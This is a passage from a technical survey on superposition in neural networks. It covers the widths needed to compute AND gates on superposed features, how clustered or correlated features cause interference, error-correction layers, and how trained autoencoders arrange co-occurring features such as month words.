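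Suppose a network with a million dimensions is scaled for 22 mutually perpendicular active features, which give a length of √22, or 4.7. The theorem allows this length to vary by about √(22/1,000,000) = 0.005, ignoring logarithmic factors. Now suppose a cluster of 20 features fires together with two unrelated features, and every pair within the cluster has an overlap of 0.1. The squared length is then 20 + 38 + 2 = 60, so the length is 7.7. The AND of the two unrelated features reads about 0.61 instead of 1, which is 0.11 above the threshold of ½.

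Clusters also change the number of active features, so the input's length varies even when the features don't overlap. An input with only five active features, all perpendicular, has a length of 2.2, and a true AND among them gives a readout of about 2.

Hänni and colleagues offer a fix that adds two layers before the gates. The first sums the outputs of many random ReLU neurons, which gives a value proportional to the length of the activation vector a. The second uses this value to approximate √(L² − |a|²), where L is a target length, and adds a vector of that size in a fixed random direction. In many dimensions this direction is nearly perpendicular to a, so by Pythagoras' theorem the resulting vector has length about L. The padding disturbs each feature's readout by at most about L/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

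This method can lengthen a vector but not shorten it, so the target must be at least as long as the longest input. In the example, L² must be at least 60, so an input with five perpendicular features on receives padding with a squared length of 55. Since the variation across neurons grows with squared length, the typical error in that input's gates rises from about 0.014 to 0.17. Rare but long inputs thus make the gates less accurate on all the others.

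The repair also assumes that no squared length is much larger than k. If every pair of active features has the same positive overlap, the squared length eventually grows as k².

A common length makes one of the errors easier to remove. The false signal from an overlap c is now about cL² on every input, so subtracting a constant from each gate's readout would cancel it, although the published construction does not include this step. Padding cannot correct the readouts of the inputs themselves. If 19 of the 20 features in the cluster are on, a readout along the direction of the remaining feature gives 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 even though that feature is off, and any gate that uses this readout starts from a wrong input.

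## How much width would protect against every firing pattern?

A designer who cannot predict which features will fire together could make the network wide enough for every possible set of k active features. Li and colleagues compare that width with the width that random sets require. They use the model described earlier, which has random Gaussian directions, a gate threshold of 3/2 and a separate output unit for every pair of features. The model covers computing gates from superposed inputs, but not packing the gates' outputs into shared neurons.

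If the active set is random and log k is small compared with log m, about 8k log m dimensions make every gate correct with high probability, where log is the natural logarithm. Bringing the expected number of wrong gates close to zero takes twice as many, 16k log m, because a few rare draws contribute most of the errors. Using the best common threshold instead of 3/2 reduces these widths to 2k log m and 4k log m.

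Proposition 8.1 of the same paper shows that the required width rises to order k² log m when the active features can depend on the directions, again with the threshold at 3/2. A width of some constant multiple of k² log m makes every gate correct on every set of up to k features, with probability approaching one as the network grows. Below a smaller constant multiple, at least one set of k features makes a gate fail.

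### The worst set for one gate

The proof builds a bad set for a single gate, x AND y, when x is on and y is off. The gate's readout should be 1, and the gate fails if the other active features add more than ½. Each adds its overlap with the sum of the x and y directions, and this overlap is typically about √(2/d) in size. For k − 1 random features, the square-root rule gives a typical total of √(2(k − 1)/d).

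We now switch on the k − 1 other features for which this overlap is most positive. Each overlap is at least about √(2 log(m/k)) times the typical size, and all are positive, so their sum grows in proportion to k − 1. The formula then implies that the gate fails if d is below about 16(k − 1)² log(m/k).

As an example not from the paper, suppose m = 1,000,000, k = 20 and d = 10,000. The 19 best-aligned features overlap with the gate's readout by about 0.061 on average, so together they add 1.16. With one input on, the gate then reads 2.16, more than the 2 it should read when both inputs are on. Nineteen random features would typically add 0.062 in total, about as much as a single best-aligned feature. The network would need about 54,000 dimensions to keep this gate correct on its worst set.

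There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of 20 features out of a million. Very few of these sets do this much harm, but one of those few could be a cluster of features that fire together.

A width of order k² log m is enough to protect against every firing pattern. Interference is at most k times the largest overlap, which is of order √(log m/d) among m random directions in d dimensions. At this width, the largest overlap is small enough that interference stays within the margin even if all k overlaps are that large and have the same sign.

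### Other directions and other readouts

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that replacing random directions with better ones can save little width when storing features. They allow any feature directions and any linear readouts, even readouts that don't resemble their features' directions. Every readout must be within ε of the correct value for every input with at most k nonzero features, each between −1 and 1. For fixed ε, a width of order k² log m is enough, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

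Their lower bound shows that a bad set exists whatever directions and readouts the designer chooses. The overlaps of every readout with every direction form an m × m table of rank at most d. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, because each readout responds to its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with such a diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/k in size. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are so many such pairs that some readout has an overlap of this size with at least 2k features. At least k of those overlaps share a sign, so when these k features fire together, the interference exceeds ε.

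The same lower bound holds for boolean features when each readout only has to fall on the correct side of its own threshold, provided k is below √m. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't lower the bound. However, a more elaborate decoder can recover every sparse input exactly from order k log(m/k) dimensions by finding, among all the feature values that could have produced the activations, the set with the smallest total magnitude. Most of the quadratic width requirement therefore comes from reading each feature with a single weighted sum.

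Li and colleagues give an even more compact code for gates, which stores the active set without feature directions. It numbers the features from 1 to m and stores the coefficients of a polynomial in y, the product of (y − l)² over the k active features l. The polynomial is 0 at an active feature's number and at least 1 at an inactive feature's number. The values for two features therefore add up to 0 only if both are on, and this sum is linear in the coefficients. So 2k coefficients are enough to read every AND on every set of exactly k features, which for k = 20 means 40 numbers. But with a million features, some of those numbers can have about 240 digits. The margin of 1 is tiny relative to their size, so even slight noise would ruin the result.

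*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies a more restricted decoder, closer to the networks of Elhage and colleagues. It reads each feature by taking the dot product with that feature's own direction, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. The features are boolean, and the output only has to be positive for exactly the features that are on. If the features fire independently and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the network can handle up to order d/log m active features on average. This guarantee holds for a fixed set of directions on all but a small fraction of inputs.

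They give an exact test for whether the decoder works on every input with k features on. It does if and only if, for each feature, the sum of its k most positive overlaps and the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones is less than the squared length of the feature's direction. The positive overlaps are the worst case when the feature is off, and the negative ones when it is on. A bias can separate these cases only if there is a gap between them. With Gaussian directions, the largest safe k is at most of order √d and at least of order √(d/log m).

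An equiangular tight frame does better because all its overlaps have the same size, the smallest possible for the given m and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when m is much larger than d, the largest safe k is about √d/2, so 20 active features need about 1,600 dimensions. At that k, there is almost no margin left. Such frames exist only for particular combinations of m and d, and never for more than d(d + 1)/2 features.

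| Source | Task | Directions | Readouts | Active features | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AND of every pair | Gaussian | sum of two directions, threshold 3/2 | random set of k | k log m |
| Li and colleagues | AND of every pair | Gaussian | sum of two directions, threshold 3/2 | every set of up to k | k² log m |
| Garg and colleagues | storage | any | any linear readout | every set of up to k | between (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m |
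| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | storage | evenly spread, small overlaps | own direction, bias and ReLU | independent, k on average | k log m |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | storage | Gaussian | own direction, bias and ReLU | every set of up to k | between k² and k² log m |

### Bounds from counting tasks

When the gates' outputs also share neurons, the limit that Adler and Shavit derive by counting parameters applies as well. If one architecture is to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs, each list needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters need at least order m′ log m′ bits. At fixed depth and precision, that means order √(m′ log m′) neurons. For example, picking one pair among a million features takes 39 bits, so a list of a million ANDs takes 39 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that would fill a square weight matrix with about 2,200 rows.

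The limit still holds if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. If two tasks have different answers on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs, no single setting of the network can compute both within the allowed error. The argument works with only two features on at a time, so the bound does not contain k, and it is the same whether or not features fire in clusters.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the bound, with order √m′ log m′ neurons and no errors on any input with at most two features on. To allow k active features, they multiply the width by about k·2ᵏ·log m. For k = 20, that factor is about 21 million even without the logarithm, whereas Hänni and colleagues' constructions use a factor of about k². Adler and Shavit list this exponential growth as a limitation, along with the restriction to boolean functions and very sparse inputs. Their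 sharpest lower bounds also assume that the outputs come in a fixed order, so they may overstate the difficulty of tasks where order doesn't matter.

### Counting the patterns that occur

Real data lies between a single random set and all possible sets. We can estimate the width it needs by combining a result by Li and colleagues with a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. This estimate is our own calculation, not a published result.

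Li and colleagues show that a gate with one input on fails with a probability of roughly e^(−d/(16k)). The gate's interference follows a bell curve. Its variance is about 2k/d because the gate adds two readouts, and an error requires a deviation of ½, which gives the exponent. The exponent is the same if the directions' entries are independent random signs instead of Gaussian numbers.

When k features are on, about km gates have exactly one input on, and these dominate the errors. The expected number of wrong gates is therefore about km·e^(−d/(16k)) for one firing pattern. For N patterns it is at most N times as large, and it falls below 1 when

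d > 16k(log(km) + log N).

Each additional 16k dimensions divides the expected number by e, about 2.7. This holds even if the patterns resemble one another, and however often each occurs. The only condition is that the patterns do not depend on the directions.

The same reasoning applies to storage. A single readout has half the variance and there are m readouts to protect, so the width is 8k(log m + log N). For a million features with 20 on at once, the formulas give these widths:

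| Firing patterns that occur | Width for storing features | Width for the AND of every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 5,400 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 7,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,400 | 9,800 |
| all 4 × 10¹⁰¹ | 40,000 | 80,000 |

The width depends on N only through log N, so going from one pattern to a million less than doubles the width needed for gates. Log N reaches about k log(m/k) only when nearly every combination occurs. The formula then gives a width of order k² log(m/k), consistent with Proposition 8.1.

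At fixed k, protecting a few recurring clusters in full therefore takes much less width than protecting all combinations. This remains true if only part of a cluster fires at a time. Suppose there are 500 clusters of 30 features each, and every input activates 20 features from one cluster. Each cluster then has about 30 million possible patterns, and protecting against all the patterns in all 500 clusters takes a width of about 12,900.

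But clusters may also increase k, the number of features that are on, and k multiplies the whole expression. If two clusters of 20 fire together, 40 features are on. Protecting against a single pattern of 40 features requires about 11,200 dimensions, which is more than the width required for a million patterns of 20 features.

The constants become accurate only as k and d/k grow large. At k = 20, the next term in the expansion by Li and colleagues changes the widths by about 5%. The union bound also adds up failures as if they never coincided, although gates that share an input tend to fail together. For one random pattern, the more precise formula from Li and colleagues puts the transition from failure to success near 3,300 dimensions, compared with 5,400 from the union bound and 2,200 from the simple expression 8k log m. These widths are therefore rough estimates, too imprecise to use as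 specifications for a network.

### When the directions come from the same data

Counting patterns is not a reliable way to determine how much width a trained network needs, because the directions depend on the patterns and related features may end up with similar directions. Suppose the network has 80,000 dimensions, enough by the formula to cover every pattern of 20 features. With random directions, no two of the million features would have an overlap above about 0.026. But suppose training has given every pair in one 20-feature cluster an overlap of 0.1. When the cluster fires, each member's readout rises from 1 to 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. That exceeds the gate threshold of 3/2 even without a second active feature, so this single firing pattern wrongly switches on nearly all of the roughly 20 million gates that pair a member with an inactive feature. More width would not help unless the overlaps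 also shrank.

Aligned directions do less harm if the readouts can differ from them. Garg and colleagues construct feature directions that nearly coincide because they share a large component. The readouts share a different component, almost perpendicular to the first, so the alignment barely affects them. The network can still store every feature with a width of order k² log m, though with a larger constant. This result covers storage, whereas Li and colleagues study gates whose readouts follow the feature directions, and they leave open how reliable gates would be with correlated or learned directions.

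Since training can also reduce a common cluster's errors, the formula is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a trained network. The test by Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoids this problem by using the actual overlaps, whatever their origin. Once the directions are fixed, sorting each feature's overlaps gives the largest k at which storage works for every pattern. The test assumes that each readout equals its feature's direction, and a network that fails it may still handle all the patterns that occur in its data. If those patterns are known and not too numerous, running each one through the network would show whether the network handles them.

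## Does computing gates create new correlated features?

The correlations discussed so far arose because the inputs contained certain features together. A layer of gates also creates correlations, even when its inputs are independent. In the universal AND network, gates that fire together also have overlaps of the same sign, so their outputs can cause systematic interference in the next layer. The evidence is about computing gates in constructed networks, except for one result about storing the gates' outputs.

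### Gates that share an input fire together

When k features are active, they switch on k(k−1)/2 pairwise ANDs, or 45 when k is 10. Each active feature is an input to k − 1 of them. About 36% of the pairs of these 45 gates share an input, compared with 0.4% of pairs among all 499,500 gates on 1,000 inputs. These figures and those for the network below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

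Suppose each input is on with probability q, independently of the others. The gates x AND y and x AND z each fire with probability q². Because they share x, they fire together with probability q³, rather than the q⁴ expected if they were independent. The correlation between the two gates is q/(1 + q), or about 0.01 when q is 0.01.

The gates depend on one another more strongly than that weak correlation suggests. If the gates x AND y and y AND z are both on, x AND z must be on too. With q = 0.01, all three fire together on one input in a million, compared with one in a trillion if they were independent.

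Clusters of input features produce larger clusters of gates. If 20 features always fire together, so do the 190 gates computed from their pairs. Repeating the all-pairs step makes the number of active gates unmanageable. Ten active features give 45 active gates, then 990, then almost 490,000.

### They also overlap with the same sign

In the universal AND network, the gate x AND y uses the neurons that connect to both x and y. One of those neurons also serves x AND z if it connects to z, which has probability p. It serves a gate on two other inputs only if it connects to both, which has probability p². With p = 0.05, gates that share an input therefore have 5% of their neurons in common, and gates with no shared input have 0.25% in common.

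When x and y are the only active inputs, the neurons for the gate x AND y output 1 and all others output 0. We can treat this pattern as the gate's direction. None of its entries is negative, so the overlap between two gates' directions is never negative.

This explains the interference in the earlier table that grew in proportion to the number of active inputs. Suppose ten inputs are on, including x but not y. The nine active gates that share x each add 0.05 to the readout of x AND y, so the readout is 0.45 instead of 0, close to the margin of ½. The other 36 active gates would add only 0.09 in total, even if none of their contributions cancelled.

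### An objection to stacking layers

In a 2024 online discussion of an early version of the construction, a commenter argued that the lack of negative outputs from a ReLU layer is an obstacle to computing in several steps. Without negative outputs, the directions of the features the layer computes in superposition overlap positively. A second layer of ANDs then could not rely on positive and negative overlaps among its inputs being equally likely.

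The commenter suggested that a bias might fix this. After discussing it with Jake Mendel, who helped develop the construction, the commenter reported that a bias can help, but that gates sharing a variable still seemed to overlap positively. That might make a general recipe for multi-step computation difficult, and they did not resolve the question.

A calculation shows that a bias can remove only part of the interference. With ten inputs on, the average neuron in the example outputs 0.10. Subtracting this amount from every neuron lowers the average readout of gates with both inputs off from 0.10 to 0, but the readout of gates with one input on falls only from 0.45 to 0.35. Relative to the average neuron, gates with no common input no longer overlap, while gates that share an input keep a correlation of p/(1 + p), or 0.048. This formula has the same form as the one for firing because in both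 cases the two ANDs depend on one common random event.

A readout can remove the rest of this average error if it also uses neurons outside the gate's own group. This is also a calculation, not a published result. The readout takes the average output of the neurons connected to both x and y, subtracts the average for all neurons connected to x and the average for all those connected to y, and adds the average for the whole layer. The expected result is zero when the gate is off, however many inputs are on, and (1 − p)ᵏ when it is on, which is 0.60 for ten active inputs and 0.36 for twenty. The problem of the shared sign can therefore be overcome, but the signal weakens as more inputs are on, and random differences between gates remain.

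### Writing the features in new directions

Hänni and colleagues solve the problem differently, by adding an error-correction layer after each layer of gates. Without it, they note, errors could grow exponentially with depth. The correction has three steps:

1. Read every feature, including its error.
2. Write each feature to a new random group of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random weight of +1 or −1 for each neuron.
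3. Round the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

A staircase-shaped function built from eight ReLUs rounds each total to a whole number. Without errors, every total would already be a whole number. The function is flat within ⅓ of each whole number, so it removes the errors completely if they add up to less than ⅓ at each neuron. The remaining errors come from the new directions and are about √(k/d) in size, up to logarithmic factors. Some arise where three or more active features meet at one neuron and their total falls outside the range the function covers. These stay small if k is below about d^(1/3).

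Because the new weights have random signs, two gates that share an input are now as likely to overlap negatively as positively. The correction does not change which gates are on, so the same gates still fire together, but removing the matching signs is enough to answer the commenter's objection for this construction. The next layer of gates creates positive overlaps again, so the network needs another correction after that layer.

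When few features are active, Lemma 7 of the paper requires the incoming errors to be at most about 1/√d and the number of features to be at most about d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors.

A rough estimate suggests that the network has to be very wide before this helps. Suppose that d = 10,000, k = 10, and the incoming errors are typically √(k/d), or 0.03, which is the size that correction leaves. For the total error to stay below ⅓ at all 10,000 neurons, its typical size has to be about a quarter of that limit. Each neuron can then connect to only about seven features, and the network can hold about 2,200 features, fewer than its 10,000 dimensions. By the same estimate, superposition becomes possible at roughly 200,000 dimensions.

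### Features that serve many gates

Rounding removes only small errors, so the gate layer must not produce large ones. For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues therefore compute a chosen set of about m gates instead of a gate for every pair of features. They represent these gates as a graph in which each feature is a point and each gate is a line between two features.

If every feature belongs to only a few gates, each gate can have its own random group of neurons. A feature connects to the groups of all its gates. A feature that belonged to thousands of gates would therefore connect to a large share of the layer's neurons and disturb most of the readouts whenever it was on.

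To fix this, the paper splits the graph into a limited number of pieces, each with its own neurons. In each piece, the gates connect one set of features to another, and no feature has many more gates than the others in its set. The features in the smaller set can have the most gates, so each gets a private block of neurons for all its gates, which keeps features with many gates from sharing neurons. The feature at the other end of a gate connects to a random part of that block. The paper only sketches this argument, and it states without proof that every graph can be split this way.

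Splitting the graph controls how many neurons gates share, but not how many gates are on. The theorem for deep circuits allows at most k active features at every layer, including the outputs of each layer of gates. If a circuit has a gate for every pair in a cluster of 20 features, 190 outputs are on when the whole cluster fires, so the network has to be built for k = 190 instead of 20. Because width grows as k², the network would have to be about 90 times as wide.

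### Which recurring errors survive correction

Rounding removes the errors whenever they add up to less than ⅓ at each neuron, even if they affect the same readouts on every input. Random signs prevent a shift shared by many readouts from accumulating at a neuron, as in the gate layer described earlier.

However, correction can enlarge a large error in a single readout instead of removing it. In the earlier example with aligned signs, a cluster of 20 features raised the readout of an inactive feature to 0.63. The correction layer would write ±0.63 to that feature's neurons, and the staircase function would turn this into ±0.89. A second correction would raise it to 1, making the feature indistinguishable from one that is on. The first correction would have reduced an error of 0.3 to zero. These figures assume no other errors. In general, correction shrinks an isolated error if it is below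 ½ and enlarges it if it is above ½, so a cluster that pushes a readout past ½ causes a permanent mistake.

The proof also depends on drawing new random signs for each layer, independently of the activations it receives. Training does not provide this independence. It is uncertain whether trained networks correct errors at all. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on the language model GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output, which they consider weak evidence of error correction.

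### Many wrong gates at once

Gates that share an input also tend to fail together. When the active features and directions are random, Li and colleagues compare the expected number of wrong gates with reliability, the probability that every gate is correct.

Most of the difficulty comes from gates with one active input. With a threshold of 3/2, such a gate fails if the errors in its two readouts add up to more than ½. There are k(m − k) of these gates, but their errors come from only m readouts.

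Let σ = √(k/d) be the typical interference in a readout. The largest of k errors is about σ√(2 log k), and the largest of the m − k others is about σ√(2 log m), where log is the natural logarithm. All the gates with one active input are correct if these two add up to less than ½:

σ(√(2 log k) + √(2 log m)) < ½.

The expected number of wrong gates is a sum over individual gates, so it would be the same if every gate had its own independent errors. The sum of two errors has a typical size of √2 σ, and the largest of about km independent sums would be about √2 σ√(2 log(km)). This quantity must be below ½ for the expected number of wrong gates to approach zero. It is 1 to √2 times as large as the corresponding quantity for reliability, and the required width scales with its square, so this condition can require up to twice the width.

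The paper's terms "box" and "ball" come from plotting the active feature's error against the inactive feature's error. The pairs that occur fill a rectangle, the box, while independent errors would spread over a disc, the ball.

Raising the threshold above 3/2 reduces both widths because true ANDs need less of the margin. They are much rarer than gates with one active input, so their worst errors are smaller. The table lists the resulting widths in units of k log m, both for log m much larger than log k, as given in the previous section, and for m = k⁴, calculated from the paper's formulas.

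| Requirement | Threshold | log m much larger than log k | m = k⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong gates near zero | 3/2 | 16 | 20 |
| Every gate correct with high probability | 3/2 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected number of wrong gates near zero | best common value | 4 | 13.3 |
| Every gate correct with high probability | best common value | 2 | 12.5 |

When m = k⁴, the widths required by the two criteria differ by only about 10%. A network with a million features, 20 of them on at once, is close to this case, so the factor of two applies only when there are far more features.

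The simulation described earlier belongs to that range. It had no errors in 4,096 draws, but the expected number of wrong gates is 2.8 × 10¹⁹. It has k = 1,024 active features out of m = k⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹³, a threshold of 3/2, and 1.5 times the width at which reliability begins to rise. In the rare draws that account for most of the average, the readout of one active feature has an unusually large error. That error enters every gate that pairs the feature with an inactive one, so huge numbers of gates can fail at once.

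With m = k⁴, the effect is milder. At 1.2 times the corresponding width, 96% of draws had no errors, but the expected number of wrong gates per draw was 2.26. The draws that failed must therefore have averaged about 50 wrong gates each.

Grouped failures also make error rates hard to measure. In one setting, 4,096 draws gave an estimate of 0.06 wrong gates per draw, with a standard error of 0.01, but the exact expected number was 0.33. The fraction of wrong gates can be even less informative. In another setting, 85% of draws contained at least one error, yet on average fewer than one gate in 10²¹ was wrong.

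Failures cluster this strongly only when each active feature takes part in many gates. Li and colleagues study a case in which each active feature has its own set of inactive partners. Sharing reduces the required width only if each set has more than k partners. Otherwise, it is the same as for independent gates.

### What the next layer has to store

A later layer can use the gates' outputs only if the network stores them. Li and colleagues calculate the width needed for this when each gate writes its output in its own random direction. If K of the N gates are on, where K = k(k−1)/2 and N = m(m−1)/2, a width slightly above 8K log N is enough to bring the expected number of wrong readouts close to zero as the network grows.

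The result holds even though the gates' outputs are correlated. It comes from adding up the error probabilities of individual readouts, which requires only that the new directions do not depend on which gates are on. In this design, computing gates requires more width because it increases the number of active features, but the correlations among them do not increase the required width further. For a million inputs with 20 on, the formula gives about 41,000 dimensions for the 190 active outputs, compared with the previous section's estimate of 5,400 for computing the gates from one random set of inputs.

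The design gives each of the 500 billion gates its own unit to avoid positive overlaps, so the storage is in superposition but the computation is not. In deeper circuits that never erase old outputs, K also includes every active output from earlier layers, and the required width grows with K. Neither the paper's reliability results nor its result for deep circuits covers learned correlations.

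## How do trained autoencoders arrange features that fire together?

The constructions so far mostly draw feature directions at random. Training instead fits the directions to the data, including which features occur together. Most of the evidence on this comes from autoencoders, which store and recover features but do not compute gates.

### Correlated pairs in the 2022 toy models

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues read out each feature along its own direction, then add a bias and, in the main version, apply a ReLU. Some experiments used correlated sets of features, in which a single random draw turned all the features on or all of them off. Each active feature still had its own random strength between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be on at a time.

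With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, training placed the members of each pair at right angles. This works well if the second pair points the opposite way to the first. When only one pair fires, its members do not interfere with each other, and the ReLU removes the negative interference they cause in the other pair's readouts. Training placed the members of anticorrelated pairs in opposite directions, so that two features that never fire together share one dimension.

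Three correlated pairs of features don't all fit at right angles in two dimensions. Training arranged the six features as a hexagon with partners side by side, giving each pair a positive overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form this hexagon.

When there was too little room even for that, the two directions in a pair merged. The network then stored the pair's principal component, (a + b)/√2 for features a and b, and discarded the difference between them. In the experiment with three pairs, none merged when features fired in less than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged between 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three from about 25%.

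A larger network with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions also arranged the features within each set nearly at right angles, although the network as a whole was in superposition. If real networks did this too, features in the same set would barely interfere with one another.

However, the preference depends partly on the features having random strengths. Merging a pair loses the difference between the two partners, and a short calculation shows that for rare features this difference carries an eighth of the pair's total variance. If the features were boolean and always fired together, merging them would lose nothing.

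### How overlap can help

The same kind of calculation shows when an overlap between correlated features is useful. Take two features with variance v and correlation ρ. Their directions have squared length s, which no longer has to be 1, and an overlap of c. A linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU, estimates the first feature as s times its own value plus c times its partner's value, with a bias that corrects the average. The mean squared error is

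v[(1 − s)² + c² − 2ρc(1 − s)].

If s = 1, the last term vanishes and any overlap c adds c² to the error, however strongly the features are correlated. If s is below 1, the feature's own contribution is too small by a fraction 1 − s, and a correlated feature can make up part of the shortfall. The best overlap is then ρ(1 − s), which removes a fraction ρ² of the error.

Prieto and colleagues derive the general case. Write wᵢ for the direction of feature i, whose length is no longer fixed at 1, and Iᵢ for the interference in its readout. Signal and interference then add up to

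|wᵢ|² bᵢ + Iᵢ.

By a classic result on linear autoencoders, the best table of overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ projects the feature values onto the d principal components with the most variance. If the rank of the data's covariance matrix is at most d, the data never vary outside those components. The projection then leaves every input unchanged, so the readout equals bᵢ. Subtracting the feature's own contribution gives

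Iᵢ = (1 − |wᵢ|²) bᵢ.

Here each value is measured from its average, and the bias adds the average back. The interference equals the missing part of the signal, so it is constructive. In the earlier example of 500 blocks of 20 features, each direction has a squared length of 0.05, so interference supplies 95% of every readout.

Real data only approximately meet the rank condition. Variation outside the top d components is lost, which leaves an error in the readouts. This error is smaller when the variance is more concentrated in a few components.

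### Twelve features on a circle

To see whether a ReLU autoencoder would find the same solution, Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. For each input, they picked a point on the circle and turned features on at random, with higher probabilities for those near the point. Neighbouring features therefore often fired together, and opposite ones rarely did.

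The linear autoencoder reproduced the circle from the data. The ReLU autoencoder also did when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. Six dimensions are exactly enough for 12 features in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

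They repeated the test with correlations shaped like a figure of eight and a sphere. Again, the linear and ReLU networks had similar overlaps in two and three dimensions but diverged as the number of dimensions grew.

The circle saves dimensions but blurs neighbouring features together. In an exact two-dimensional circle, each direction has a squared length of 1/6, and the overlap is 0.144 between neighbours and 0.083 between features two places apart. Suppose January and March are on and February is off. Before the bias, which is the same for all 12, January and March each read 0.25, but February reads 0.29. The feature that is off has a higher readout than the two that are on, so no common threshold gives the right answer. (These figures are calculated for illustration and do not come from the experiment.)

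### Ten thousand words

The main experiment by Prieto and colleagues uses correlations from real text. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each chosen word that appears in them and a 0 for each that doesn't. They used about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation. Because each feature is the presence of a known word, researchers can check every readout against the correct answer, which they can rarely do in a language model.

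With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters weakened as the number of dimensions rose to 800.

January appears with December and February more often than with August, and a plot of the principal components of the month data shows the months in order around a circle. The directions learned by a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle, as in the synthetic data. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. When present, "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", but the contributions of all 12 months together almost cancelled.

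Prieto and colleagues also trained a linear decoder on the activations, and it recovered 98% of the variance of the month features, although none of the features' directions were perpendicular. They call this linear superposition, as opposed to nonlinear superposition, where only a nonlinear decoder succeeds. This result alone does not show that interference helps, because a separately trained decoder can also cancel interference.

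Comparing the same word in and out of context gives more direct evidence. The network could reconstruct almost nothing of "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when each word appeared alone, but it recovered more than half of the variance of each on real validation texts. In 81% of the texts containing "Beatles", the other words improved its readout. If interference were only noise, the network should reconstruct a word best when no other word is present. The variance score also counts texts without the word, so a network could not reach it by outputting "Beatles" for every text about music.

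The network's output for "Christmas" was only 0.2 from the word alone, and context helped in 81% of the texts where it appeared. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every such text. The network needed weather terms such as "barometric" to recover the word, and failed when it appeared in an unusual setting.

Most of the words that this network recovered still depended on the ReLU. In an 800-dimensional model, with a cut-off score of 0.5, 4,073 words were in nonlinear superposition and 522, the most frequent ones, were in linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 presumably include many that neither decoder recovered well.

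Frequency also affected when a group lost its structure. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the rarer Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement. Longer inputs had the opposite effect to extra dimensions. Although they contained more words at once, fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. So the data can become easier to compress even as k rises.

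### What clusters and circles do not prove

Prieto and colleagues found similar structures in autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Related words formed clusters, and calendar words formed a circle. The same structures appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This transformer had activations of width 768, and its task was to report which of 16,000 words had appeared so far in a text. It is closer to a language model than the autoencoders are, but its task still mainly requires it to store its input.

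A word can lie in the right cluster even when the network recovers it poorly. When Prieto and colleagues plotted only words with less than 30% of their variance recovered, the clusters remained. The network had placed these words along directions shared with related words, without giving them enough capacity of their own.

Features also don't need to fire together to lie on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the circle of months to a regularity in text: how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They show that the geometry survives in moderately large word embeddings (vectors that represent words) even after they remove every sentence containing two months. They explain this by proposing that a hidden variable controls the statistics. The season could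 be such a variable, since words like "snow" and "harvest" would still link months to the time of year.

Some circles arise without any correlation between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around to zero at 113, like hours on a clock. Its representations formed circles because it used sines and cosines to do the addition. A second network had to predict the direction from one US city to another, and it encoded the cities' coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept, and to 22% when they were removed. Prieto and colleagues call these features value-coding because they represent a number instead of the presence of something. To distinguish value coding from the effects of correlation, they suggest comparing the geometry with the features' actual co-firing.

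### Why weight decay favours shared directions

Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks the weights, in effect penalising the sum of their squares. Prieto and colleagues argue that it favours constructive interference because feature vectors that share directions can be shorter.

If the network reads each feature mainly from its own direction and filters out the interference, every represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about m. In the projection solution, the squared lengths |wᵢ|² are the diagonal entries of the projection, which always add up to d, the number of components it keeps. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 in the first case and 200 in the second.

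The evidence for this in the text experiment is visual. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, the clusters that had weakened at larger sizes returned and remained visible over a wider range of sizes. The researchers used UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map, and also found the clusters with two other mapping methods.

The argument compares solutions that may differ in accuracy. A network could also reach a total of 200 by giving 200 words a perpendicular direction each and dropping the other 9,800. Weight decay alone does not favour sharing over dropping, because it penalises both equally. Which solution is more accurate depends on how the features are correlated. With 500 blocks of 20 features in 500 dimensions, sharing recovers all of the variance, but 500 dedicated directions recover only 5%. If the features were uncorrelated and equally variable,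 a linear autoencoder would recover the same amount either way.

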